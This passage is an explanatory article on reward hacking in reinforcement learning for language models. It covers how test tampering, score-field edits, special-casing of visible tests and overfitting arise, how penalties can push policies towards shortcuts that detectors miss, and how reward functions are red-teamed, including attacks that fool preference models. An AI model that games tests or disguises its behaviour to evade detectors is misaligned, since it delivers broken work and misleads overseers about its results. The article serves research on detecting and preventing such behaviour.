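# Blocking reward exploits without rewarding shortcuts in reinforcement learning

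## What are a composite reward, an exploit and a shortcut?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by letting it act, scoring the result with a number called the reward, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers long used it mainly for games and robots, but now also use it in the late stages of training large language models, especially for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The designer has to write the reward as a formula, which never quite matches what the designer wants. When a system scores well by exploiting this mismatch, researchers call it reward hacking. A common response is to search deliberately for behaviours that cheat the formula, which is known as red-teaming, and then subtract points for them. Each subtraction can change which behaviour scores highest, and the new highest-scoring behaviour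 may be no better than the old one.

### A repair job as the example

Suppose a language model is given the task of repairing a broken program. It receives the code and a description of the bug, and it can read files, run commands and make edits. When it stops, a script runs a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes how to make such tasks from real software projects. A pipeline splits an accepted change into the fix and its tests, then restores the project to its state before the fix. It keeps the test script only if the script fails on the broken code and passes on the repaired code.

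The rule by which the model chooses each next step is its policy; for a language model, the policy is the neural network itself. One complete attempt, from bug report to last edit, is a rollout. Chance enters into every step, so one policy produces many different rollouts from the same bug report, and training pushes up the average:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ a rollout and $R(\tau)$ its reward. The optimum is the behaviour with the highest $J$ under a given $R$. Training may not reach the optimum, because it starts from what the policy already does and strengthens the behaviours that receive more reward. A behaviour that the policy never tries receives no reward, however high that reward would have been.

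The designer's intended objective is a correct repair, and passing the tests only approximates that. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write $r^{\star}$ for the true objective and $\tilde r$ for the reward used in training. They call $\tilde r$ misspecified whenever it does not rank outputs in the same order as $r^{\star}$. A reward that is one point too high for every rollout does no harm, because the ranking stays the same.

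### Where the terms come from

Few designers stop at a single number. A composite reward adds bonuses to the task score and subtracts penalties:

$$R(\tau)=S(\tau)+\sum_i b_i\,B_i(\tau)-\sum_j \lambda_j\,P_j(\tau)$$

$S$ is the task score, here 1 or 0 from the tests. Each $B_i$ measures something the designer wants to encourage, such as a readable layout, and $b_i$ is its weight. Each $P_j$ measures something unwanted, and $\lambda_j$ is its penalty weight. Often $P_j$ is 1 when a detector (a program, classifier or model that looks for cheating) flags the rollout. Honest work that a detector flags is a false positive. Writers on software testing, including the Qwen Team, also use that term for a different error, a wrong solution that passes its tests.

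Most task scores in coding and mathematics come from program checks. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a small, real composite reward. The experimenters trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 competitive-programming problems, with a reward that added a term for passing the tests to a term for laying out the reasoning in a set format. The evaluator for the test term was leaky. The experimenters used a stricter evaluator only for auditing, which makes it a held-out measure, meaning a quality check that never contributes to the reward.

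When no program can check quality, developers collect human judgments on pairs of answers and train a second model to predict which answer people prefer. This preference model outputs a single score, which Wang and colleagues note can come to depend mostly on features such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting. A judge model, usually another language model, can instead grade the rollout directly. *The Verification Horizon* reports using judges with written rubrics for web pages, where appearance and behaviour matter but pass/fail tests capture neither. The team found that padding the source code could raise scores from judges that only read it, so they added a judge that operates the page in a live browser.

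Any of these terms can reward something that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's frequent goblin metaphors to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, this term favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without either word. The personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins, and the metaphors spread to responses given without that personality.

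Penalties do not always need a detector. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, sets out one that had become standard in training language models against a preference model:

$$r_t = r_\varphi-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

At each token, roughly each word, the formula takes the preference model's score $r_\varphi$ and subtracts a penalty that grows as the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ gives that token a higher probability than a frozen earlier copy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ would. The penalty lowers the reward for drifting from the earlier copy, whether or not the drift is an exploit.

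### Exploits and shortcuts

An exploit gets reward by defeating the scoring. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a simulated grading pipeline that took code solutions inside a structured data file. The models learned to alter a score field instead of solving the task. The other standard exploit is changing the tests. The Qwen Team reviewed rollouts from one of its models on its training tasks and found tampering with the tests in 3.69 percent and with the evaluation scripts in 8.25 percent. These rollouts passed less often than average (47 and 41 percent, against 60), but that may be only because the model tampered on tasks it was already failing.

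A model takes a shortcut when it gets reward without doing the intended work, but doesn't tamper with the scoring. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles about eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a logical rule that explains each train's direction. A good answer might be that trains with a red car go east. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. The verifier, the program that decides whether an answer is correct, accepted these lists because it checked only whether the answer gave every train in the puzzle the right direction. IBM Research's second case is probably more typical. Its experimenters rewarded models for summaries by counting overlapping word sequences, and the models produced summaries with plenty of overlap that were less useful and less coherent.

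Most papers call both exploits and shortcuts reward hacking. Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking by what the policy takes advantage of: surface features such as length, reasoning that the verifier cannot distinguish from genuine reasoning, the judge, or the environment of tests, tools and logs. The first two groups are mostly shortcuts and the last is mostly exploits. Manipulating a judge is hard to classify as either, because the policy flatters a judge model and feeds it instructions in the same way, by writing an answer.

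Coding has its own awkward cases. The Qwen Team found repairs fitted too closely to the visible tests in 30 percent of the rollouts it reviewed, more than any other suspect behaviour on its list. These repairs leave the tests intact and make only ordinary edits, but the program may still be broken. A model can also copy the official repair if the project's version history still contains it. The copied patch is entirely correct, and a test script that checks only the finished code cannot distinguish it from a patch the model derived itself.

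*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) had to distinguish honest work from cheating. The study gave coding models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, in a sealed environment with the answers removed, and examined what they did. Viewing the full project history with a routine command counted as honest, even when it happened to reveal later work, and so did reproducing a fix from memory of the training data. Searching later changes for the official fix counted as cheating, and searching the version-control system's raw storage or scanning the disk for hidden tests counted as worse.

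*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, applied nearly the opposite rule in one task where agents often read the test set's answer labels. It instructed judges not to count this in itself as reward hacking, as long as the submitted solution did not incorporate the leaked information and did no better than chance on fresh data. Gui classifies a rollout by what the agent tried to use, and *BAITBENCH* by what it submitted, so the same rollout can count as cheating in one study and not in the other.

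One way to classify a doubtful case is to ask whether the behaviour would still earn reward if the agent could not reach the tests, the score or the answer key. Overfitting to visible tests is a shortcut because it would still earn reward if those tests determine the reward, whereas copying a leaked repair is an exploit because it would not. Recall from memory also counts as a shortcut under this criterion. Gui treats it as honest work, which is defensible because human engineers remember things too.

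### Why one test cannot cover both

The distinction matters because a reward can be safe against exploits and still give credit for shortcuts. Even if the train puzzles run in a sealed container where no model can touch the verifier, a list of names still earns full marks. Conversely, a judge model may rank honest answers very well and still give top marks to one that contains a line addressed to the judge. *The Verification Horizon* makes a similar distinction between faithfulness, which is how much of the user's intent the reward reflects, and robustness, which is whether that holds up against adversarial inputs and a policy that keeps getting stronger. It describes unit tests as fairly robust but covering only a small part of the intent, and judges built on language models as faithful but easier to game.

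Each property therefore needs its own test. To test resistance to exploits, someone tries to defeat the scoring, and the reward passes if the attempts fail. To test for shortcuts, the designer scores rollouts of known quality, including lazy ones, and sees whether the reward ranks them correctly, or runs a second check that the lazy answer should fail.

Helff and colleagues built a check of this second sort. They verify a model's answer to a train puzzle twice, once on the original puzzle and once on a copy in which every train and car has a new name but colours and other attributes stay the same. The rule about red cars still works on the copy, but the list of names fails because no train there has those names. An answer that passes on the original and fails on the copy is a shortcut.

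By this measure, GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models, 40 shortcuts occurred in the ten easier difficulty levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. Models from the GPT-4 family produced none, but they differ from GPT-5 in too many ways for that to establish what causes the shortcuts. Two training runs that differed only in the verifier provide better evidence. The gap between the two scores opened partway through training and kept widening when the original check was used as the reward, but stayed near zero when the renaming check was used.

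All of this comes from one family of puzzles, and the renaming check catches only shortcuts that depend on the trains' names. A "rule" that identified each eastbound train by its full description would pass both before and after the renaming.

### How a penalty reaches the policy

Many recent experiments on language models, including the one with the leaky evaluator, use a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. It runs several rollouts of the same prompt and scores each against the others:

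$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Training makes a rollout with positive $A_i$ more likely and one with negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose that four rollouts of the repair job are an honest fix, a rollout that changed the tests, an honest attempt that failed, and one that gave up at once. Their rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their $A_i$ values are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training reinforces the tampering as much as the fix. Now suppose a detector flags the tampering, with a penalty weight of 0.5. The rewards become 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The tampering still has an $A_i$ of +0.30, so training still reinforces it, but less.

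In this group, the tampering rollout's advantage turns negative only when the penalty weight exceeds two thirds. At a weight of 1.5 it is the lowest in the group, at −1.15, while the advantage of the rollout that gave up rises from −1 to −0.23, even though its behavior hasn't changed. Advantages depend only on reward differences within the group, so adding a point to all four rewards changes nothing. A penalty works by changing how rollouts rank against each other, so it needs a better rollout in the group to rank above the tampering. If all four rollouts tamper and the detector flags them all, their rewards are equal and, as *RePO* (2025) notes of any such group, the learning signal vanishes.

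### From a boat race to current models

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for finishing the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The scoring worked correctly, so this is a shortcut. Google DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a bonus for steps toward the goal, which changed the optimal policy from finishing the race to going in circles.

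Current models often do such things, at rates that vary widely with the setting. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on a set of cybersecurity evaluations by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute. AISI caught all five models trying to cheat, in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs. Judges in *BAITBENCH* classed 57.1 percent of final solutions as reward hacking, while Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates of zero for two Claude models and 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling such rates because they are specific to the tasks and tools used. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models reward hack more often.

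## Why can a penalty that blocks one exploit make another bad behaviour pay best?

A penalty reduces reward only for the behaviours that a detector flags. Training then moves towards whichever other behaviour scores highest, which may be a shortcut that the detector rarely flags. A heavier penalty does not always help, because detectors also flag some honest work. Past a certain weight, the expected loss from false positives is larger than the expected reward for trying.

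### Four behaviours and one weight

In an invented example with invented numbers, a policy doing the repair job can respond to a bug report in only four ways. It can attempt an honest repair, edit the tests until they pass, special-case the visible inputs, or decline the task. Special-casing means adding code that recognises the inputs in the visible tests and returns the expected outputs, while the program stays broken for all other inputs.

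| Behaviour | Expected task reward | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Editing the tests | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Special-casing the visible inputs | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Declining | 0 | 0 |

The designer knows about test editing and built the detector for it, so the detector catches 95 percent of it. It catches special-casing one time in five, and it wrongly flags one honest attempt in twenty. Each flag subtracts λ. A behaviour with expected task reward $\bar S$ and flag chance $p$ therefore has expected reward

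$$U(\lambda)=\bar S-\lambda p$$

Each behaviour's expected reward after the penalty, plotted against the penalty weight λ, is a straight line. It starts at the task reward $\bar S$ and falls by the flag chance $p$ for each unit of λ. Two lines cross where λ equals the difference in task reward divided by the difference in flag chance. Three of these crossings determine which behaviour has the highest expected reward: test editing with special-casing, special-casing with honest work, and honest work with declining.

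$$\frac{1.00-0.90}{0.95-0.20}\approx 0.13\qquad \frac{0.90-0.30}{0.20-0.05}=4\qquad \frac{0.30-0}{0.05-0}=6$$

Editing the tests has the highest expected reward below about 0.13, special-casing from there up to 4, honest work from 4 to 6, and declining the task above 6. Mixing these behaviours at random can't beat the best single one, because the expected reward of a mixture is an average of the expected rewards of its parts.

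| Behaviour | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.30 | 0.25 | **0.05** | −0.05 |
| Editing the tests | **1.00** | 0.05 | −3.75 | −5.65 |
| Special-casing | 0.90 | **0.70** | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Declining | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Suppose the designer sets the penalty weight λ to 1 and checks the reward by trying the known attack. Editing the tests scores 0.05 and honest work scores 0.25, so the reward passes the check. But special-casing scores 0.70, nearly three times as much as honest work. Any λ above about 0.78 would pass the same check, because test editing then scores less than honest work, but honest work does not score highest until λ reaches 4.

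Training may still take a while to find special-casing. Until it does, honest work earns the highest reward of the other three behaviours at λ = 1. The designer may see test editing disappear and honest repairs increase, and reasonably conclude that the penalty worked. But once a rollout happens to special-case an input, training starts to reinforce that behaviour.

As the penalty weight λ rises, the optimum can only move to a behaviour with a lower flag chance, whatever the numbers. Raising λ takes more reward from behaviours that are flagged more often, so one behaviour can overtake another only if it is flagged less often. In the example, the successive optima have flag chances of 0.95, 0.20, 0.05 and 0. A heavier penalty therefore favours behaviour that is rarely flagged, which helps only to the extent that the detector flags bad behaviour more often than good.

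The upper limit of 6 comes entirely from false positives. If the detector never flagged honest work, honest attempts would score 0.30 at every weight, declining would never score higher, and any weight above 3 would work.

### Easy tasks, hard tasks and a better detector

The range from 4 to 6 is fairly narrow, and it disappears if the task gets harder. Suppose honest attempts succeed only 20 percent of the time and everything else stays the same. Honest work now beats special-casing only when λ is above 4.67, but declining already beats honest work at 4, so no λ makes honest work best. Special-casing is best up to 4.5, and declining is best above that.

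The cut-off is a success rate of 0.225 for honest work. Special-casing's net reward falls to zero, the same as declining, at λ = 0.90/0.20 = 4.5. Honest work must still be worth more than zero at that weight, so its task reward must exceed 4.5 × 0.05 = 0.225. In general, honest work can be the optimum only if its ratio of task reward to flag chance is higher than the shortcut's. In the original example, the ratio is 6 for honest work and 4.5 for special-casing.

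A designer who cannot find a good penalty weight can therefore change the ratios. If the detector catches 60 percent of special-casing rather than 20 percent, honest work earns more than special-casing above a weight of 0.60/0.55, and the range of weights at which honest work earns the most reward widens to about 1.1 to 6. The next table gives this range for three levels of difficulty, with the same false positive rate throughout.

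| Honest success rate | Detector catches 20% of special-casing | Detector catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.67 to 16 | 0.22 to 16 |
| 0.30 | 4 to 6 | 1.1 to 6 |
| 0.20 | none | 1.3 to 4 |

With the weaker detector, a penalty weight of 1 works on the easy task, but special-casing earns the highest expected reward on the other two. A weight of 5 works on the easy and medium tasks, but declining earns the most on the hard one. If a training set contains all three tasks, any single weight makes special-casing or declining the best-rewarded behaviour on at least one of them. With the better detector, every weight between 1.3 and 4 works on all three.

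The table assumes that the detector behaves the same way on every task, which is optimistic. Suppose that in a different project it catches 60 percent of special-casing but also flags 10 percent of honest attempts, and that honest attempts succeed 30 percent of the time. Honest work then has the highest expected reward when the penalty weight is between 1.2 and 3. That range doesn't overlap with the original range of 4 to 6, so no single weight suits both projects.

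Some experimental evidence supports the part about hard tasks. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) attributes the hacking in its training runs to the policy being unable to earn enough reward by solving problems correctly, so it shifted to rewriting tests, which offered the same reward. If that is the usual cause, choosing tasks that the policy can solve reasonably often may reduce hacking without changing the penalty.

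### Displacement, over-avoidance and avoiding the detector

In the example, a penalty between 0.13 and 4 causes displacement, meaning that one unintended behaviour becomes more common because the designer penalised another. The replacement may be a shortcut, as here, or another exploit. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments in which penalising the hacks a detector could catch led policies to a high rate of hacks it could not catch.

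When λ is above 6, the penalty causes over-avoidance, in which the policy does less of the task, or none of it, because attempts risk a flag. *RLVP* (2026) calls the extreme form the "inaction trap" and reports that when policies were trained on a penalty alone, with no reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero on every random seed. The same would happen in the invented example without the task reward, because honest work would score −0.05λ and declining would score 0, so declining would score higher at any positive weight. Milder forms are probably harder to notice. A policy might stop opening test files because the detector tends to flag rollouts that touch them, and then fail on bugs that are hard to understand without reading the tests.

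A policy can also learn to keep the unwanted behaviour but change how it looks, so that the detector is less likely to flag it.

### Bonuses that leave the optimum alone

A penalty is meant to change which behaviour is best, whereas a bonus for progress is usually meant to help the policy find the behaviour that was already best. Such bonuses are used in tasks where reward is so rare that random attempts would take too long to find it. Researchers call this reward shaping, and it goes wrong in much the same way as penalties do.

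Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example with a bicycle. Each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so riding forward and back again earns a point each time. Repeating this for ever earns more than reaching the goal. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 trained a simulated cyclist with a bonus for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a football robot that earns a bonus for getting the ball and ends up vibrating against it without trying to score. The boat in CoastRunners circled its lagoon for the same reason.

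Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer first assigns every state a number Φ, the potential, as a rough guide to how promising that state is. A state here is everything about the current situation that matters for what happens next, such as the contents of the files and the commands run so far. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ then earns the extra reward

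$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The discount γ is a number from 0 to 1. Later rewards count for less when γ is below 1, and all steps count equally when γ = 1. The theorem is that adding $F$ to any reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever Φ the designer picks.

The idea of the proof is that the bonuses cancel. Each state's potential enters the sum once when the policy arrives and leaves it again when the policy moves on. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes out the total over $T$ steps:

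$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\bigr)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

When the bonuses are added up, only the terms for the first and last states remain. In a task that never ends, the last state's term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer has to set Φ to zero in every final state, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) also states. Either way, the bonuses change the total reward of every policy that starts in $s_0$ by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the policies' ranking stays the same. Near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, which is useful when training stops short of the optimum.

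In the bicycle example, if successive points along the road have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns 3 extra points, but a step back now loses 3. Riding forward and back therefore loses 2 points in total, as it did before the designer added any extra points.

### Why a penalty cannot take this form

Suppose the designer of the repair job writes the penalty for test editing as a potential. The natural choice is Φ = −λ in every state where the tests differ from the originals, and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 1, the policy loses λ when it edits the tests. But Φ has to be 0 in the final state, so the last step adds 0 − (−λ) = +λ, which cancels the penalty. If the designer breaks this rule and leaves Φ at −λ in final states with edited tests, the penalty takes effect, but the guarantee no longer holds, because the total added reward now depends on which final state the policy reaches.

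No choice of Φ can stop test editing from being optimal, because a potential-based term leaves every optimum in place, including a bad one. The theorem doesn't cover any penalty that does stop it, so it can't rule out side effects. The designer has to find out by other means which behaviour becomes optimal instead.

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary. As Parr explains, this means that for any bonus or penalty of a different form, there is some environment in which it changes the optimal policy. It may change nothing in the environment a designer is using. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of one fixed environment, and it is larger than the set of potentials. For example, among the four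 behaviours, a penalty with a weight of 0.1 is not potential-based, but it leaves the optimum unchanged. Test editing still scores 0.905 against 0.88 for special-casing, so the penalty fails to stop it from paying best.

A bonus meant to guide the policy can easily be written in the potential-based form. Suppose the designer wants the policy to reproduce a bug before trying to fix it. With a plain bonus of 0.1 for reproducing the bug, a policy that does so and then gives up scores better than one that declines outright. If the potential Φ is instead 0.1 once the bug is reproduced and 0 at the end, the same policy gains 0.1 and later loses it, for a total of zero. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) reports that, for bonuses outside this form, rewarding a milestone only once stops the policy from collecting the same bonus repeatedly but can still change which rollouts rank higher, while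 a bonus on every step can favour rollouts that drag on. The rewards studied there included penalties for stagnation and did not have the potential-based form's guarantee.

A potential-based bonus always cancels out, but it can still help because it arrives early. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, these bonuses lead to the same updates as building Φ into the initial estimates of how valuable each state and action is. The bonus is in effect a hint about where to look. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad Φ can slow learning without limit and steer exploration away from the useful states, even though the optimal policies are unchanged.

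When GRPO trains a language model using one total score per rollout, a potential-based bonus with γ = 1 adds the same constant to every rollout in the group, so it has no effect. The bonus can help only if the training method gives credit to individual steps.

### Could a reward be safe against every policy?

If one penalty leads to another problem, a designer might hope to keep adding terms until no problem is left. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examined whether that could succeed, starting from a definition. Take two reward functions, such as the true objective and the reward used in training, and a set of policies. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

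$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

A pair of reward functions is hackable over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected reward under one function and lower it under the other. If no switch does this, the pair is unhackable, and raising the expected training reward never lowers the expected true reward, though it may leave it unchanged.

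Their example is a robot that cleans three rooms, which its owner values equally. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because no choice of rooms that scores higher is worse for the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner would rather have the two rooms cleaned. Small differences in value can also make a reward hackable. A reward of 1 for each room is safe when the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen but is worth less.

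The main result covers the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. On that set, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same expected reward, or if both rank all policies in exactly the same order. (The abstract mentions only a constant reward, but the theorem includes both cases.) So on that set, no training reward can be simpler than the true objective and still be both informative and safe.

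The four behaviours show how randomness causes this. Suppose the designer sets λ to 5 and values only genuine repairs, so that honest work is worth 0.30 and the other three behaviours are worth 0. Honest work then gets the highest training reward, 0.05, followed by declining, special-casing and test editing. The training reward differs among three behaviours that the designer values equally, but it never reverses the designer's ranking, so the true and training rewards are an unhackable pair on these four policies. Now add a policy that works honestly on half its rollouts and special-cases on the other half. Its true value is 0.15, and its training reward is −0.025, the average of 0.05 and −0.10. Declining has a true value and a training reward of 0, so switching from the half-honest policy to declining raises the training reward but loses every genuine repair.

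Skalse and colleagues show that if a pair of rewards is unhackable and neither is trivial, the two rewards rank all policies alike. The proof is short when an agent can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between policies, then follow the chosen one throughout. It mixes a policy that is best under both rewards with one that is worst under both. As the weight on the best policy goes from 0 to 1, both expected rewards rise steadily, so any other policy must match one of these mixtures under the first reward and one under the second. If the two mixtures were different, a mixture halfway between them would beat the policy under one reward and lose to it under the other, making the pair hackable. Every policy therefore matches the same mixture under both rewards, which makes the rankings identical. Policies that choose each action from the current state alone need a different proof, but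 the conclusion is the same.

The result still holds if the set contains only policies whose reward is within some small margin of the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic. It fails for finite sets, such as the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment. If at least two policies in a finite set behave differently, then for any true reward there is a second reward that forms an unhackable pair with it and is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

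The negative result means that adding penalties will not make a reward safe against every possible policy, unless the finished reward ranks all of them exactly as the designer would. It does not show that training will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", because a reward counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order from the designer. Some reversals hardly matter. A robot learning to wash dishes would get a low score for solving climate change, which makes the reward hackable, but the robot would not do that anyway. They suggest that future definitions could ignore small losses or weigh reversals by how likely training is to encounter them. In practice, they recommend limiting which policies are possible or how hard training optimises.

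The result for finite sets of policies is more encouraging, though it depends on which policies are in the set. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a set of only two, a trusted reference policy and the optimum of the repaired reward, and proves that the repaired reward and the true one are unhackable on that set. So if the new optimum scores higher than the reference under the repaired reward, it is no worse under the true one. This guarantee does not extend to any other policies.

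The same limit applies to a designer who checks a reward against a list of known behaviours. At λ = 5, the invented reward ranks all four correctly. Suppose the policy discovers a fifth, making the program suppress the error message instead of fixing the cause. If that passes the tests 60 percent of the time and the detector flags it as rarely as it flags honest work, it scores 0.35, seven times as much as an honest attempt.

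## How is a reward function red-teamed, and what does passing show?

A red team looks for weaknesses in a reward function before it is used in training. The simplest method scores a fixed list of bad outputs, a stronger one uses a language model to generate new ones, and the strongest trains a policy to produce them. A reward function passes if every attack scores below a good solution. Reward functions that pass a weak search often fail a stronger one, so a pass means little without a description of the search.

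### Scoring a fixed list

The designer collects bad outputs, pairs each with a correct output for the same task, and checks that the reward ranks the correct one higher. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) automates this for verifiers, which are programs that check maths answers, code and tool calls (a model's structured requests to other software). The method takes tasks with known answers and alters the answers in set ways, for example by adding a contradictory final answer or by writing code that works only on the visible tests. It then runs each altered answer through the verifier under test and a stricter one. An answer that only the first verifier accepts points to a likely bug.

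Ray's deliberately faulty verifiers accepted 56 to 87 percent of the wrong answers, while the strict versions accepted none. The more informative test used an existing open-source maths checker, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right number but did not mark it as the final answer. Ray describes this as a mismatch with a stricter format rule, which is fair, since some designers would accept those answers.

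A list of exploits can also be used to test judge models. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) measured how often seven judges accepted each of 14 kinds of empty answer, such as bare punctuation or an unsupported claim to be correct, on 471 maths problems. The researchers then trained a small model against these judges 36 times. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs, but the kind of answer the judge accepted most often was the first to take over in only 6 of them. Multiplying the judge's acceptance rate for each kind by how often the model produced it before this training identified the first exploit in all 12.

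A list of attacks shows what a judge would accept, but the designer also has to sample the policy to see which attacks it is likely to try. The original model gave such answers only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the experimenters had to raise the rates artificially. Their result is therefore good evidence about which exploit comes first, but not about how often exploits take over in ordinary training.

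A judge's ordinary accuracy was also a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9 percent accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a judge with 93.3 percent accuracy in only one of three.

### Asking a language model for attacks

A language model can propose bad outputs that the designer did not think of. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested a mild version of this against a preference model in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They had a language model rewrite answers in five styles, including biblical prose and satire, and kept the rewrites that gained the most reward, but none succeeded as an attack. A program that swapped words for synonyms succeeded on 19 percent of prompts under a loose criterion and on none under a strict one.

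This is weak evidence about how well prompting can work, because rewriting a decent answer in another style seldom makes it bad, and nobody asked the model to look for weaknesses in the scoring. When experimenters do ask, the results depend heavily on the model. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports that Llama models were much worse than Qwen models at finding exploits in coding tasks when told to look for them. If one model finds no exploits, the reason may only be that it is bad at finding them.

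### Training an attacker

An attacker can also learn from the reward itself. Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that one preference model overrates. Its reward was

$$R_{\text{adv}}=\begin{cases}R_1-kR_2 & \text{if } R_1>T\\ R_1-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$R_1$ is the score from the preference model under attack, and $R_2$ is the score from another preference model. $T$ is the average $R_1$ of ordinary answers to the same prompt. The attacker therefore has to score above average with the target model, and after that it gains most by writing an answer that the other model scores low. The weight $k$ is usually above 1, and the constant $C$ is large enough that missing the threshold always gives a lower reward. Without the $R_2$ term, the attacker could do well by writing good answers.

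The experimenters first used a third preference model as a stand-in for true quality. Under the strict criterion, an attack succeeded if it scored above average with the target and about two standard deviations below average with the stand-in. The trained attacker succeeded on all 128 test prompts, with four attempts at each. A policy trained for three times the useful number of steps only to raise the target's score succeeded on 1.3 percent.

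They then attacked three leading preference models and asked people to compare the answers. The attacks fooled the models in 79 to 100 percent of cases, compared with 13 to 24 percent for the simpler methods. One model overrated answers that repeated the prompt, another long text with nonsense in the middle, and the third text without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, so a list of attacks from an earlier project may be a poor test of a new reward.

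The team also used the attacks to repair the preference model, adding about 1,000 of them to its training data as examples of bad answers and retraining it from scratch. After two rounds the attacker no longer succeeded, and policies trained on the repaired model improved for two to three times as many steps as before. The whole process took about three times as much computing time as ordinary training. But the attacker looks for disagreement between preference models, so it can miss answers that they all overrate.

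In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) widened the search to text that no person would write. Their attacker writes ordinary text, a fixed table swaps each token for another, and a preference model scores the resulting gibberish. That preference model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. Reference answers written by GPT-5 averaged 17.48, while random gibberish averaged −3.42 and never outscored them. After the attacker was trained with GRPO, its gibberish averaged 43.78, and all 800 samples outscored their references.

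A designer who had tried only random gibberish would have seen the reward function pass easily. Ordinary training may never find these strings, because a policy starts from normal language and training often penalizes it for drifting away, though the experimenters turned that penalty off.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train an attacker and a detector against each other, then use the detector to adjust the reward in normal training. They call the attacker the Hacker and the detector the Auditor. The preference model under attack stays fixed throughout. The attacker maximises

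$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)+\lambda_A\log A(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(H\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

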